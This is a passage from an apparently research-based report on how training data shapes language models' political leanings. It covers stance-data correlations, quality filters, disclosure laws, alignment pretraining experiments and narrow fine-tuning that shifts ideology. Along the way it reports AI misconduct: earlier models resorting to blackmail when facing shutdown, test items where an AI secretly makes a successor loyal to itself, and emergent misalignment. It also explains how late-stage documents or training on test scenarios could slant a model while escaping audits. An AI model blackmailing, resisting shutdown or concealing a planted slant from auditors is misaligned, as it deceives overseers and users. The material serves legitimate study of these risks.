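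A model's stance on an issue is its average agreement with the relevant statements, with the sign reversed for statements that oppose the policy. The test includes both a statement and its negation because base models often agree with any statement they are given. A model that agreed equally with both would score near zero, so only a model that switches its answer when the meaning switches gets a score far from zero.

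Most models favoured welfare, environmental protection, a liberal society and an open foreign policy, and opposed free-market economics, budget restraint and restrictions on migration. Pythia was the main exception. It slightly favoured restrictions on migration and was near the middle on foreign policy and budgets. Hardly any model showed a clear leaning on law and order, where the leaning in the data was also weakest.

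### What the correlation of 0.88 can support

Each pairing of a model with one of its datasets gives eight points, one per issue, with the data's stance on one axis and the model's on the other. The Pearson correlation is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 when there is no linear relation. It averaged 0.88 across seven pairings. The lowest correlation, 0.66 for Pythia and the Pile, is not statistically significant. The highest was 0.96, for OLMo 3 after supervised fine-tuning and the data used for it. Five of the seven pairings involve OLMo 3, so the average mostly reflects one model family.

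Eight points are also very few. Falcon2's correlation with RefinedWeb is 0.88 as well, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98.

The choice of issues also inflates the correlation. Support is the left-wing position on four of the eight issues and the right-wing position on the other four, so any left-leaning corpus or model will tend to score above zero on the first four and below zero on the rest. A hypothetical model that leans left equally on every issue, scoring 0.5 on the left-wing policies and −0.5 on the right-wing ones, would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb, based on the published counts. This is slightly higher than Falcon2's actual correlation. A high correlation therefore mainly shows that the data and the model both lean left. To test whether a model leans furthest left where its data do, an auditor would have to reword the issues so that support is always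 the left-wing position, then recalculate the correlation.

The result also cannot show that a model's stances match its own corpus in particular, because the stances of RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997. Falcon2 correlates with RefinedWeb at 0.88, so its correlation with the Pile must be between 0.84 and 0.91, although the Pile was not in its training data. Choosing corpora that share no documents rules out one explanation for the similarity between models, but these corpora still draw heavily on the same English-language web.

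The correlation does not prove causation. The strongest evidence about where the leaning comes from is probably that OLMo 3's base model already leaned in the same direction as the finished assistant, so post-training cannot be the only source. Post-training may still have strengthened the leaning, since the stance in the fine-tuning data was significantly stronger than in the pretraining data on five of the eight issues.

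### What a causal test would need

A causal test would have to change the politics of a corpus and keep everything else the same. A team could train one model on Dolma 3 and another on a copy in which neutral documents of similar length and style replace half of the left-leaning ones. A third model, trained on a copy with the same number of random replacements, would show how much replacing any documents changes the answers. All three would need the same starting weights and post-training, and the team would have to repeat the experiment with several random seeds and replacement sizes. If the models' stance moved further with each larger replacement of left-leaning documents, and random replacements had no similar effect, the left-leaning documents would be the cause.

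Even then, the team would not know which documents had mattered. Forum posts, newspaper editorials and academic papers may all lean left but affect the model differently, so the team would have to replace one kind at a time. Each run requires pretraining a model from scratch, which is affordable only for small models, and small models may react differently from large ones. Waight and colleagues ran a cheaper experiment that added scripted news at the end of training. Other researchers have controlled pretraining documents, but to shape a model's conduct rather than its politics.

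### How a quality filter can tilt a corpus

Quality filters can tilt a corpus by accident, as the length filter did in the rent-cap example. Most large corpora pass through quality filters, many of which are now classifiers. A language model such as Llama 3 70B rates sample pages for educational value, a classifier learns to predict the ratings, and the developer keeps the pages with high scores. According to *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), developers used this method to build several prominent corpora, including FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC. The study also shows that rewriting a text in Wikipedia's style can raise its score enough to get it into the training data.

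The effect of a filter on political balance is simple to write down. If R is the left-to-right ratio before filtering, and the filter keeps a fraction p(left) of the left-leaning documents and p(right) of the right-leaning ones, then

R after = R before × p(left) / p(right)

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 left-leaning and 1,000 right-leaning documents, and 400 of the left-leaning ones and 200 of the right-leaning ones are written in an encyclopedic style. A filter that does not measure political leaning keeps 80% of the documents in that style and 10% of the rest. It keeps 380 left-leaning documents and 240 right-leaning ones, so the ratio of left to right rises from 1 to about 1.6. If the style were more common among the right-leaning documents, the corpus would tilt right instead.

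Real filters respond to features unrelated to quality. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports classifiers whose scores depended on the length of a text. Removing long documents from the high-quality examples did not fix this. The bias disappeared only when the researchers also matched the lengths of the low-quality examples. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that filters based on similarity to chosen documents removed between 11.2% and 44.6% of the mentions of named entities, such as people and places, while most of the toxic content passed through the quality filters.

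These three studies show that the mechanism is possible, but none of them measured political leaning, so they don't show that it has tilted a particular corpus. Dolmino 3 is more heavily filtered than Dolma 3, yet its left-to-right ratio is nearly the same (1.66 against 1.77). Its sources are quite different, however. Political documents from the 94 news outlets fell from 1.29% of the corpus to 0.12%, while political documents as a whole fell only from 6.0% to 4.9%. An auditor who looked only at the ratio would have missed the removal of most of the mainstream press from the political content.

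### What closed developers must disclose

Outsiders cannot sample a secret corpus, but two laws oblige developers to publish a summary of theirs.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. Enforcement was scheduled to start on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none of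 them from a major provider. At that time, providers of new models were already required to publish summaries but faced no penalty if they didn't.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind generative AI systems released since 2022. The summary must cover twelve topics, which are listed in Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The bill text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* includes fine-tuning in its definition of training, so developers cannot leave out post-training data. The law sets no penalty of its own, and the state would probably enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

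xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has sued to stop California from enforcing the law against it. The company argues that the law compels speech and exposes trade secrets, and that even a partial account of its sources would help rivals. California replies that summaries help people to judge where a system's biases might come from. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026, and xAI asked an appeals court to reverse that decision on 18 November. The court had not ruled by 28 November, so the duty still applies.

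Set against the four operations of curation, the two laws reach about this far:

| Operation | EU template | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Names large public datasets and the biggest scraped sites; for licensed data, only that it exists and its type | Sources or owners of datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them |
| Remove | Measures against illegal content; general approach when using part of a large public dataset | Whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data |
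| Repeat | No entry | No specific topic |
| Write | Which AI models generated synthetic data | Whether the developer used synthetic data |

The list of scraped sites is the most useful item for finding a slant. A large developer must name the top 10% of the domains it scraped, by amount of content. An auditor could match these to known news outlets, as Ceron and colleagues did. But the developer need not say how much text came from each site, and the list would miss most copied material, such as the reposted state media in CulturaX.

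The European Commission deliberately left the question of balance out of the rest of the EU form. It does not require the "exact mix and composition of data sources", and it asks for the size of the text data in only three bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. To protect trade secrets, it also excludes ordinary data selection from the section on removing content.

If a developer deleted half of the left-leaning documents in the Dolma 3 sample, it would lose less than 2% of all documents, but the left-to-right ratio would fall from 1.77 to 0.89, so right-leaning documents would outnumber left-leaning ones. The size band on the European form would stay the same and the list of top sites would probably look much as before, so the developer could fill in the form truthfully and nobody reading it would notice the deletion. California would require the developer to say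 that it had processed the data and why, though "to improve quality" might be enough. The summaries published so far are very general. OpenAI's groups its data into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and human trainers, and synthetic data.

Neither law would reveal the kind of slant that Ceron and colleagues measured. If a summary were false, an investigator with access to the data would at least have a specific claim to check.

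A more informative disclosure need not take much computing time. Ceron and colleagues' classifiers took about 24 hours per 100,000 documents on a single graphics processor, so a developer could label a sample of 200,000 in about two days. It could label samples from before and after each filter and publish only the counts, from which rivals would learn very little about where to find good data.

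## Pretraining on documents written to shape a model's conduct

A developer who wants a model to behave a certain way can write documents in which AI systems behave that way and add them to the pretraining corpus. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining models from scratch on corpora that differed only in their content about AI. The design resembles the one needed to test whether pretraining data causes a model's political leaning, but the experiment concerns how AI systems behave, not party politics, so only some of its findings carry over to ideology.

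The team worried about what models learn from the web, where novels, films and research papers describe many AIs that lie, seize power or resist shutdown. A base model that has to predict what an "AI assistant" would do may draw on those descriptions and behave the same way. Researchers call an AI misaligned when it pursues ends that its developers and users do not intend, and aligned when it does not.

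### Four corpora with different AI content

Each model had 6.9 billion weights. The team pretrained it on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of more selected material, a stage that developers call midtraining. A full training run cost about $35,000. The four main versions were:

- Unfiltered: the web text as it was.
- Filtered: the same text without most documents about AI, which the team replaced with other documents from the corpus.
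- Bad examples: the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs behave badly.
- Good examples: the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs behave well.

The keyword filter removed any document containing a term such as "OpenAI" or "Skynet", and any document that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous". It removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, including a lot of harmless material, such as an article about a university discussion on the ethics of military AI.

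To measure the result, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions from articles and textbooks on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model must design its successor, and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. For the 2,671 questions drawn from articles, other language models wrote roughly 2,800 documents per question for each side, in the form of research papers, news stories, lecture transcripts and science fiction. The team generated no documents for the 1,503 textbook questions, so the answers to these show whether the training affects situations that the documents did not cover.

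The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The last column is for models that had also gone through post-training and were instructed to be "helpful, honest, and harmless".

| Version | Base model, covered topics | Base model, held-out topics | After post-training, covered topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples | 51% | 40% | 21% |
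| Good examples | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the 45% and 51% may partly reflect a small model's inability to process the questions reliably. The bad examples also made no difference on the held-out topics. The good examples had a much larger effect that extended to those topics, though the held-out questions had the same format and dealt with similar dangers.

### Why adding text did more than removing it

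Suppose a corpus has nine stories in which an AI resists shutdown and one in which it complies. Deleting the nine leaves a single example, from which a model can learn very little. Adding ninety stories of compliance instead keeps the nine, but 91 of the 100 stories now end with the AI complying.

The real filter had a similar weakness, since it left the model with almost no text about how an AI behaves when the stakes are high. The filtered model's answers on personality tests were closer to random than the others', which Tice and colleagues take as a sign that it had learned little about how an AI system should act. The good documents, by contrast, often describe an AI that considers the harmful option and explains why it rejects it. Adding the filter to the good examples helped only slightly, lowering the base model's rate from 9% to 4%.

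The comparison is biased towards adding documents over filtering, because the team wrote its documents to match the test questions while the filter was crude. When the team tried more general material, the benefit mostly disappeared. Models trained on classic novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal machine companion, did much worse than models trained on the targeted documents. The team suspects that too much of the novels' text is plot and scenery, or that a small model cannot apply a story's lesson to a decision about its own shutdown.

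The targeted documents barely changed the models' scores on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits such as openness and agreeableness, and lowered average performance on seven ability tests by only two to four percentage points. An auditor who checked only a model's personality and general abilities would have little reason to suspect that anyone had added five billion tokens on one subject.

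### How much survived post-training

All the models then received the same post-training on 2.15 million example conversations, followed by preference training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples then made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Without that instruction, the figures were 13% and 35%. The team then trained the models on about 730 million more tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions, and the rates changed little.

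This is good evidence that pretraining can have effects that ordinary post-training does not remove. But the post-training was not a hard test of this, because its safety examples mostly taught models to refuse toxic or dangerous requests from users and had little to do with power-seeking or deception by the AI itself. Any examples that did address those subjects presumably encouraged the same behavior as the good documents.

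The model trained with bad examples was the most misaligned of the four before post-training, but afterwards its misalignment rate was 21%, well below the unfiltered model's. Tice and colleagues point to earlier research suggesting that a model that has seen a lot of bad behaviour represents it more distinctly, making it easier for post-training to suppress. The documents may also have taught something about good conduct, since they explained why the AI rejected the aligned option. Both explanations are uncertain. The model's misalignment had already begun to fall during midtraining, while the team was still adding bad examples, and the team could not explain the drop. The team also trained each version only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

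The timing of the documents changed the outcome. The team made more versions with only 500 million synthetic tokens, about a tenth of the original amount, either spread through midtraining or added in a short extra stage covering the last 1% of training. Bad examples raised the base model's rate to 67% and 74%, too high for confusion to explain. After post-training, these models were still at 42% and 43%, above the unfiltered model's 34%. Good examples in the last 1% lowered the base model's rate to 1%, and it ended at 9%, the same as the model that had seen good examples throughout.

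Adding the documents late in training therefore captured most of the benefit with a fraction of the data, and bad examples did lasting harm only when they were added late. Someone who wanted to shift a model's conduct would not need to control its whole corpus. Any team with access to the final stage could add half a billion tokens, which is less than 0.1% of these models' training data.

An auditor could not reliably infer from the finished models' scores what documents they were trained on. Ranking them by score would place the model trained on 5.5 billion tokens about treacherous AIs ahead of the one trained on ordinary web text. OLMo 2, an outside model tested for comparison, scored 8%, slightly better than the model trained on good examples. The European disclosure form would not help much either, since it covers which AI models wrote synthetic documents but not what the documents argued.

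### When later training contradicts the documents

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied what happens when post-training conflicts with the planted values. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading crews to voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter, under which each voyage goes to the qualified crew with the least work so far that year, regardless of price. Another set described clerks who always pick the cheapest crew. The team trained models on one set or the other, fine-tuned them on 8,192 assignments where both rules gave the same answer, and then tested them on cases where the rules gave different answers.

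A model of about 110 billion weights trained on 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90% of the time. When the team repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) changed so that the clerk picked the cheapest crew against the charter, adherence fell to 13%. The reverse experiment had a smaller effect, reducing how often a model trained on the profit documents chose the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%.

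In conversation, the two charter models answered questions about the charter's clauses about equally well and stated a preference for rules over profit at about the same rate, although one of them had largely stopped following the rules. An output audit would detect this change by having the model assign crews, but not by asking about its values.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for correct results as it practises a task, also weakened the planted values. In one smaller model, the charter documents raised adherence by 34 percentage points after fine-tuning on examples, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues also cite a March 2026 OpenAI study by Korbak and colleagues, in which the effects of such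 documents tended to disappear when post-training taught the model to reason.

These results come from an invented game, mostly with one training run per condition, and the team warns that commercial developers may have better methods. Even so, they limit what the experiment by Tice and colleagues can show. Planted values seem to last when later training reinforces them or doesn't address the subject, but a small amount of contrary training can override them in practice. Whether they last therefore depends partly on who controls post-training. A developer who wants the slant can make sure its later data agree with it, while an outsider who slips documents into a corpus depends on the developer never training on the same subject.

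### From machine conduct to politics

The crew game is closer to politics than the shutdown questions are. Political parties disagree about whether to share work evenly or give it to the lowest bidder, and documents moved models towards either answer. Tice and colleagues acknowledge in their impact statement that any method of shaping values "could be used to align models toward values held by bad actors", and that this also applies to post-training.

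The quantities are plausible for a political subject. Ceron and colleagues' RefinedWeb sample of 200,000 documents had a stance of 0.36 on an expanded welfare state, with 658 in favour and 310 against. If a curator added 2,000 documents opposing the policy, about 1% of the sample, the stance would become

(658 − 2,310) / (658 + 2,310) = −0.56

so a corpus that had favoured the policy would now lean clearly against it. One per cent of a whole corpus is a lot of text about any single issue.

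How far political documents would change a model's conduct is less certain. The documents in the alignment experiment described what AI systems do, so they bore directly on the character the model plays when it answers. A newspaper column against welfare spending mainly teaches a model what columnists write. A curator would probably influence the model more with stories in which an AI assistant advises people against welfare spending, but none of these experiments compared the two kinds of document on a political question.

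Removal may also work better in politics than it did here, because deleting one side of a political argument leaves the other side's documents for the model to copy, as the length filter did with the rent cap. Deleting most of the text about AI left the model no clear alternative. The finding that adding documents works better than removing them is therefore specific to a subject on which good examples were already scarce.

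Another difference is that almost everyone, including the people who design post-training, wants an AI that does not deceive its developers, whereas people disagree about welfare. Depending on the company, later training could therefore reinforce a planted political stance, counter it or not address it. The 9% that survived post-training does not predict how much of a political slant would survive.

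### The same method in open use

Anthropic trains its Claude models on documents of this kind. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model learns from a company's emails that someone plans to shut it down and that this person is having an affair. Earlier Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail. The team trained a base model on synthetic documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

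Stories worked here, unlike the rewritten novels. The models were far more capable, and the stories narrated the character's reasons for each decision, which may explain the difference. Reasons mattered a great deal in related experiments on example conversations. Conversations in which the assistant avoided a tempting wrong lowered the rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The benefit of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour and so pushed in the same direction.

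Kutasov and colleagues worried that a model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. Their experimental models that recalled the text better also tended to behave better, so the researchers think the models had absorbed at least some of it. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. In a similar test, misconduct was also more common when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A user who asked such a model about its values would mostly learn about the character in the documents.

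OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The October 2026 revision organises it around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand human values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters, says that current models do not yet fully reflect the revised text and that OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help them internalise its principles.

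### What separates a declared document from capture

Ideological capture depends on concealment, but Anthropic released its constitution in January 2026 under terms that let anyone reuse the text. Anthropic argues that publication lets people see "which of Claude's behaviors are intended versus unintended", so that they can make informed choices and give feedback. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly argues for AI that more people can understand and help shape.

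*Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how, in late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values. Anthropic confirmed that it had trained the model on the text and published the full constitution the following month or so. Until then, users were talking to a model shaped by a value document they could not read. The episode also shows that auditing a model's outputs can sometimes recover what a developer trained it on. This worked because the model had memorised a particular text. If it had learned the same values only from millions of different stories and articles, there would have been no single document to extract.

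Publishing the documents that shape a model's values lets people object to them but doesn't give people a say in what they contain. Anthropic sought comments from outside experts on Claude's constitution and plans to keep revising it. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them, while developers and users can direct the models only within those limits. A user who thinks the values are wrong can complain or switch to another product. If a landlords' association openly published a constitution telling its chatbot to oppose rent caps, that would be advocacy rather than capture, but a tenant who never read the document would get the same slanted advice as if it were secret. Claude's constitution is more than 35,000 tokens long, so most users probably won't read it.

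Auditors can also use a published text as a standard to test the model against, but only where the text is specific. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so do not teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. Political disputes involve many hard cases, and a company could defend almost any balance of answers as consistent with a vague principle.

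A developer can also train a model on scenarios like those in the test it will face. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on invented scenarios that resembled the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5 then scored close to zero on that test, but misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike those in its training. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Similarly, a company could train a chatbot on the questions in a well-known political survey. The chatbot's answers to the survey would then appear to confirm the company's published commitment to even-handedness, even if the chatbot remained biased on other questions.

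The strongest objection is that the constitution leaves open much of what the training data teaches. Claude uses the constitution to write many kinds of training material, including conversations, model answers and rankings of answers. A sentence about fairness could produce a thousand stories in which fairness means equal shares, or a thousand in which it means keeping what one earns, and either set could be attributed to the same published text. Anthropic acknowledges that behaviour may depart from the constitution and that some specialised models do not fully fit it, and says it aims to release more material for evaluation and transparency. The training documents would be the most useful material to release, because outsiders could then count how many stories teach each meaning of fairness. Tice and colleagues released theirs, about 11 billion tokens, along with the filtered corpora and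 the models.

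## Narrow fine-tuning data that shifts views on unrelated subjects

A curator can change a model's views on crime without training it on anything about crime. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 questions and answers about economics. The model's answers on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste then moved in the same political direction as the economics answers. The training answers were factually defensible, and the datasets passed OpenAI's moderation check. Businesses routinely adapt models by fine-tuning them on similarly small datasets.

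### The economics questions

The team had Claude Opus 4 answer each question three times in one response, once from the perspective of a right-leaning school of economics, once from that of a left-leaning school, and once as a balanced textbook would. The instructions required dry academic prose and banned mention of political parties, politicians and culture-war topics. The training data included only the questions and answers, not these instructions. Using Claude to write data for a GPT model also guarded against a known effect in which a model can pick up traits from a related model's output, even when the content of that output has nothing to do with those traits.

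One question was "What determines the optimal tax base for revenue collection?" An economist could defend any of its three answers. The right-leaning answer is that taxes on capital and corporate profits are especially costly, because investment responds strongly to them, and that narrow tax bases with low rates are better. The left-leaning answer is that capital income and wealth are concentrated at the top, so taxing them is essential to a progressive tax system. The balanced answer weighs efficiency against fairness and the cost of collection.

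Each set of answers trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1, which went through the 200 examples four times.

### Breadth

To measure how far the effect spread, the team asked each copy questions on ten other subjects. GPT-4.1, acting as an LLM judge, scored the answers from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 1 (strongly left-leaning). For a question p on subject k, the shift is

Δₖ(p) = s̄ₖ(p, fine-tuned) − s̄ₖ(p, original)

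where s̄ is the average score over repeated answers. Breadth is the range of subjects on which the average shift is reliably different from zero. A negative number is a move to the right.

| Subject | Original score | Right-leaning set | Left-leaning set | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | 0.65 | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment | 0.63 | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Health and medicine | 0.58 | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
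| Moral questions | 0.55 | −0.15 | +0.16 | −0.03 |
| Cultural taste | 0.54 | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| Average of all ten | 0.58 | −0.20 | +0.20 | −0.05 |

Training on the right-leaning set lowered the model's score on criminal justice from 0.65 to about 0.33. Both slanted sets shifted the model's views on all ten subjects in the expected direction, while its answers to questions about hobbies and games barely changed.

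The result does not depend much on the judge. Judges from three other model families largely agreed on which subjects the model's views had shifted and in which direction. The team also ran a test without a judge, in which the model chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option in 159 pairs. The original model chose the left-leaning option 70% of the time, compared with 42% after fine-tuning on right-leaning economics and 86% after fine-tuning on left-leaning economics. Each figure is an average over both orders of the options. In the first version of the test, the right-leaning option always came first, which exaggerated the rightward shift.

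The two slanted copies were still about as good at mathematics as the original model. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they scored 94.1% and 94.5%, compared with 94.6% for the original. A company that checked only whether its fine-tuned model still worked would not have noticed the slant.

### Amplification

A model can also pick up a slant from examples in its prompt, without any training. The team therefore gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the training examples and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on every topic. Amplification is the extra shift that fine-tuning produces:

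amplificationₖ = Δₖ(fine-tuned) − Δₖ(prompted)

On economics questions held back from training, the right-leaning examples produced a shift of −0.21 when placed in the prompt, most of the −0.26 shift from fine-tuning on them.

On the ten other subjects, the effect of prompting depended heavily on which political side the examples came from. On average across the published figures, five left-leaning examples in the prompt moved the model 0.15 to the left, not far short of the 0.20 from fine-tuning. Five right-leaning examples moved it only 0.01 to the right, compared with about 0.20 from fine-tuning. On criminal justice, the right-leaning prompt moved the model 0.11 to the left, while fine-tuning moved it 0.31 to the right, an amplification (fine-tuning minus prompting) of −0.42.

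Graham and colleagues suggest that a company could use such prompts as a cheap preview of which way fine-tuning will push a model. They warn that fine-tuning can also shift the model's views on subjects where the prompt has no effect. For the right-leaning economics, most of the shift was on such subjects, so a company relying on the preview would have expected almost no shift. The prompt itself may push GPT-4.1 to the left, since five answers by a snobbish lover of classical music also moved it left on most subjects.

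### The balanced answers as a control

The fine-tuned models sometimes gave extreme answers. When the team asked the right-leaning copy what it thought about Black people, it answered that "remaining disparities primarily reflect differences in acquired skills and preferences" rather than continuing discrimination. When asked to make the best case for violent revolution, the left-leaning copy argued that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it.

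To count such answers, the team wrote 85 prompts designed to draw out extreme right-wing views and 85 for extreme left-wing views. On the right-wing prompts, the original model had an extremity score of 0.09 out of 1, while the right-leaning copy and the copy trained on balanced answers both scored 0.28. In a rerun with more repetitions, the original scored 0.14, the balanced copy 0.29 and the right-leaning copy 0.40, so more than half of the increase occurred even with balanced data. Earlier studies found that fine-tuning on almost any data can weaken a model's safety training, which probably explains much of the balanced copy's increase. The extreme quotations are therefore weaker evidence of an ideological effect than the breadth scores, where the balanced set produced only about a quarter of the rightward shift.

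The balanced set also complicates the replication on Gemma-3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. Training on left-leaning economics answers moved Gemma's score by +0.087 and training on right-leaning ones moved it by −0.039, but the balanced answers moved it by −0.060. The right-leaning copy ended slightly to the left of the balanced copy. Gemma started at 0.58, on the left side of the neutral point of 0.5, so these two copies may have become more neutral. The forced-choice test gave the expected order, with the right-leaning copy choosing the left-leaning option 21% of the time, the balanced copy 32% and the left-leaning copy 46%. On this smaller model, there is good evidence for a leftward effect but mixed evidence for a rightward one.

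### Workplace advice, business finance and food safety

Nobody is likely to fine-tune a chatbot on 200 essays about tax theory by accident, so the team also built datasets that a business could plausibly use.

One set has 50 questions about workplace policy, answered in the voice of a human-resources consultant. When asked about requiring everyone to be in the office five days a week, the consultant urges caution because such rules burden carers and disabled employees most. Training on this set moved the model's answers on other subjects by +0.15, about 90% as far as the left-leaning economics data did on the same measure. Some of the workplace questions are already close to party politics, such as one about a colleague's pronouns. A set of 62 questions on business and finance, such as pricing and revenue forecasts, is a better test of harmless-looking data. Its market-minded and progressive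 versions moved the model's answers by −0.14 and +0.13, roughly three-quarters as far as the academic economics data did.

The food-safety experiment scored answers from 0 (scientific) to 1 (credulous) instead of from left to right. One of its training sets gives accurate advice in the tone of a wellness magazine, explaining that bacteria can double every 20 minutes while praising "wholesome" food. This set moved answers about health by 0.48 and answers about hiring by 0.46. It also moved answers to the hobby questions by 0.27, so the scale partly measures tone. A more informative test used 40 prompts from users with dangerous beliefs, such as one who planned to stop taking insulin. The model's score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.58. However, the market-minded business set lowered that score to 0.51 without any wellness language, so the cause may not be specific to food or pseudoscience.

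All of these answers came from a language model, so the team also tested human writing, using 147 questions and answers from three right-leaning American think tanks and 92 from two left-leaning ones. The right-leaning set moved the model by −0.07 and the left-leaning set by +0.11. These results show that the effect doesn't require synthetic text, but they are weaker evidence of how far the effect of training on a narrow subject can spread, because the texts cover openly political subjects, including gun policy and immigration.

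### Mixing in generic data

Diluting a narrow dataset with ordinary material, a common suggestion, reduced the shifts but did not eliminate them. The team mixed each economics set with an equal number of everyday requests, including coding questions. The left-leaning set still moved all ten subjects, by an average of +0.10 instead of +0.20. The right-leaning set's average shrank to −0.02, and only environment and science still showed a reliable shift.

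The original GPT-4.1 had written the answers to the everyday requests, so half of the mixture trained the model to answer as it had before. Generic data from another source might protect the model less. GPT-4.1 already leaned left, which may explain the difference between the two sides, since rightward training had to work against that lean.

### Earlier experiments

*How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) reports that fine-tuning a model on slanted answers about one subject can also slant its answers on others. The researchers collected about 6,000 questions on six subjects, including immigration, race and science, and had GPT-4 write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from one subject, after removing questions that touched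 on the others. They measured bias on a scale from −1 to 1, as the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning ones. After fine-tuning on right-leaning answers about race, GPT-3.5 had a strong right-leaning score on science.

The team then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on less data. A hundred left-leaning pairs about gender and sexuality pushed the model's scores on economics and race close to −1 and its score on immigration from near neutral to about −0.7. A hundred right-leaning pairs moved economics and race well to the right but left immigration almost unchanged. The slant also survived when 1,000 biased pairs were mixed with Alpaca, the collection of machine-written exercises, and made up only about 2% of the training set. Alpaca alone moved the model to the left, which fits the drift on immigration that Bhatia and colleagues later measured with the same dataset.

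The prompt that Chen and colleagues used to collect answers told the model to express a distinct political ideology, so the scores show which side a model takes when asked to take one. The same model might stay neutral in ordinary use. GPT-4 also judged answers from models that had learned from GPT-4's own partisan writing, although the team found that human annotators mostly agreed with its labels.

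In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a related effect called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on computer code with security flaws, and the models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. Other teams reproduced the effect by fine-tuning on bad medical advice and on examples of cheating on tasks, and also found it in models that reason before answering.

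A curator who copied these experiments would have to use fairly conspicuous data, since the 2024 answers took sides on political questions and the 2025 data was harmful in itself. Later work found that neither feature was necessary. Betley and colleagues found that training on outdated bird names could make a model take on an unexpected identity, and a 2026 study by Terry found that training on preferences for sports teams changed a model's political answers. Graham and colleagues added evidence that defensible material can push a model's views consistently to one side.

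### Why one opinion might bring others with it

The leading explanation is that a model infers what kind of person would write the training examples and then answers as that person. Marks and colleagues describe how a base model learns to imitate writers. People's opinions come in clusters, so some of those writers distrust regulation and also hold certain views on crime or gender.

The tax question shows how this could work. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the words in the right-leaning answer, including its warnings about taxing capital. The model could fit the 200 answers by learning a separate habit for each subject, such as taxes or wages. It could also make one broader change and lean towards a type of writer it already represents, a market-minded academic who would have given all 200 answers. Training may produce the broader change more easily. When the team later asked this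 copy about transgender people, its answer included the claim that the spread of transgender identification "raises legitimate questions about social contagion effects" and an objection to "compelled speech". The tax answer does not mention gender, but both answers have an academic voice and express distrust of government mandates.

Weak clues can add up to strong evidence. Suppose each answer is 1.1 times as likely to come from a conservative academic as from a neutral one. A single answer is almost no evidence about its author. If the answers were independent, 50 of them would multiply the odds that the author is conservative by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, and 200 would multiply them by about 190 million. Real answers by the same author are not independent, and training does not calculate these odds directly, but it rewards a model for predicting all 200, which the model can do better by using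 what they share.

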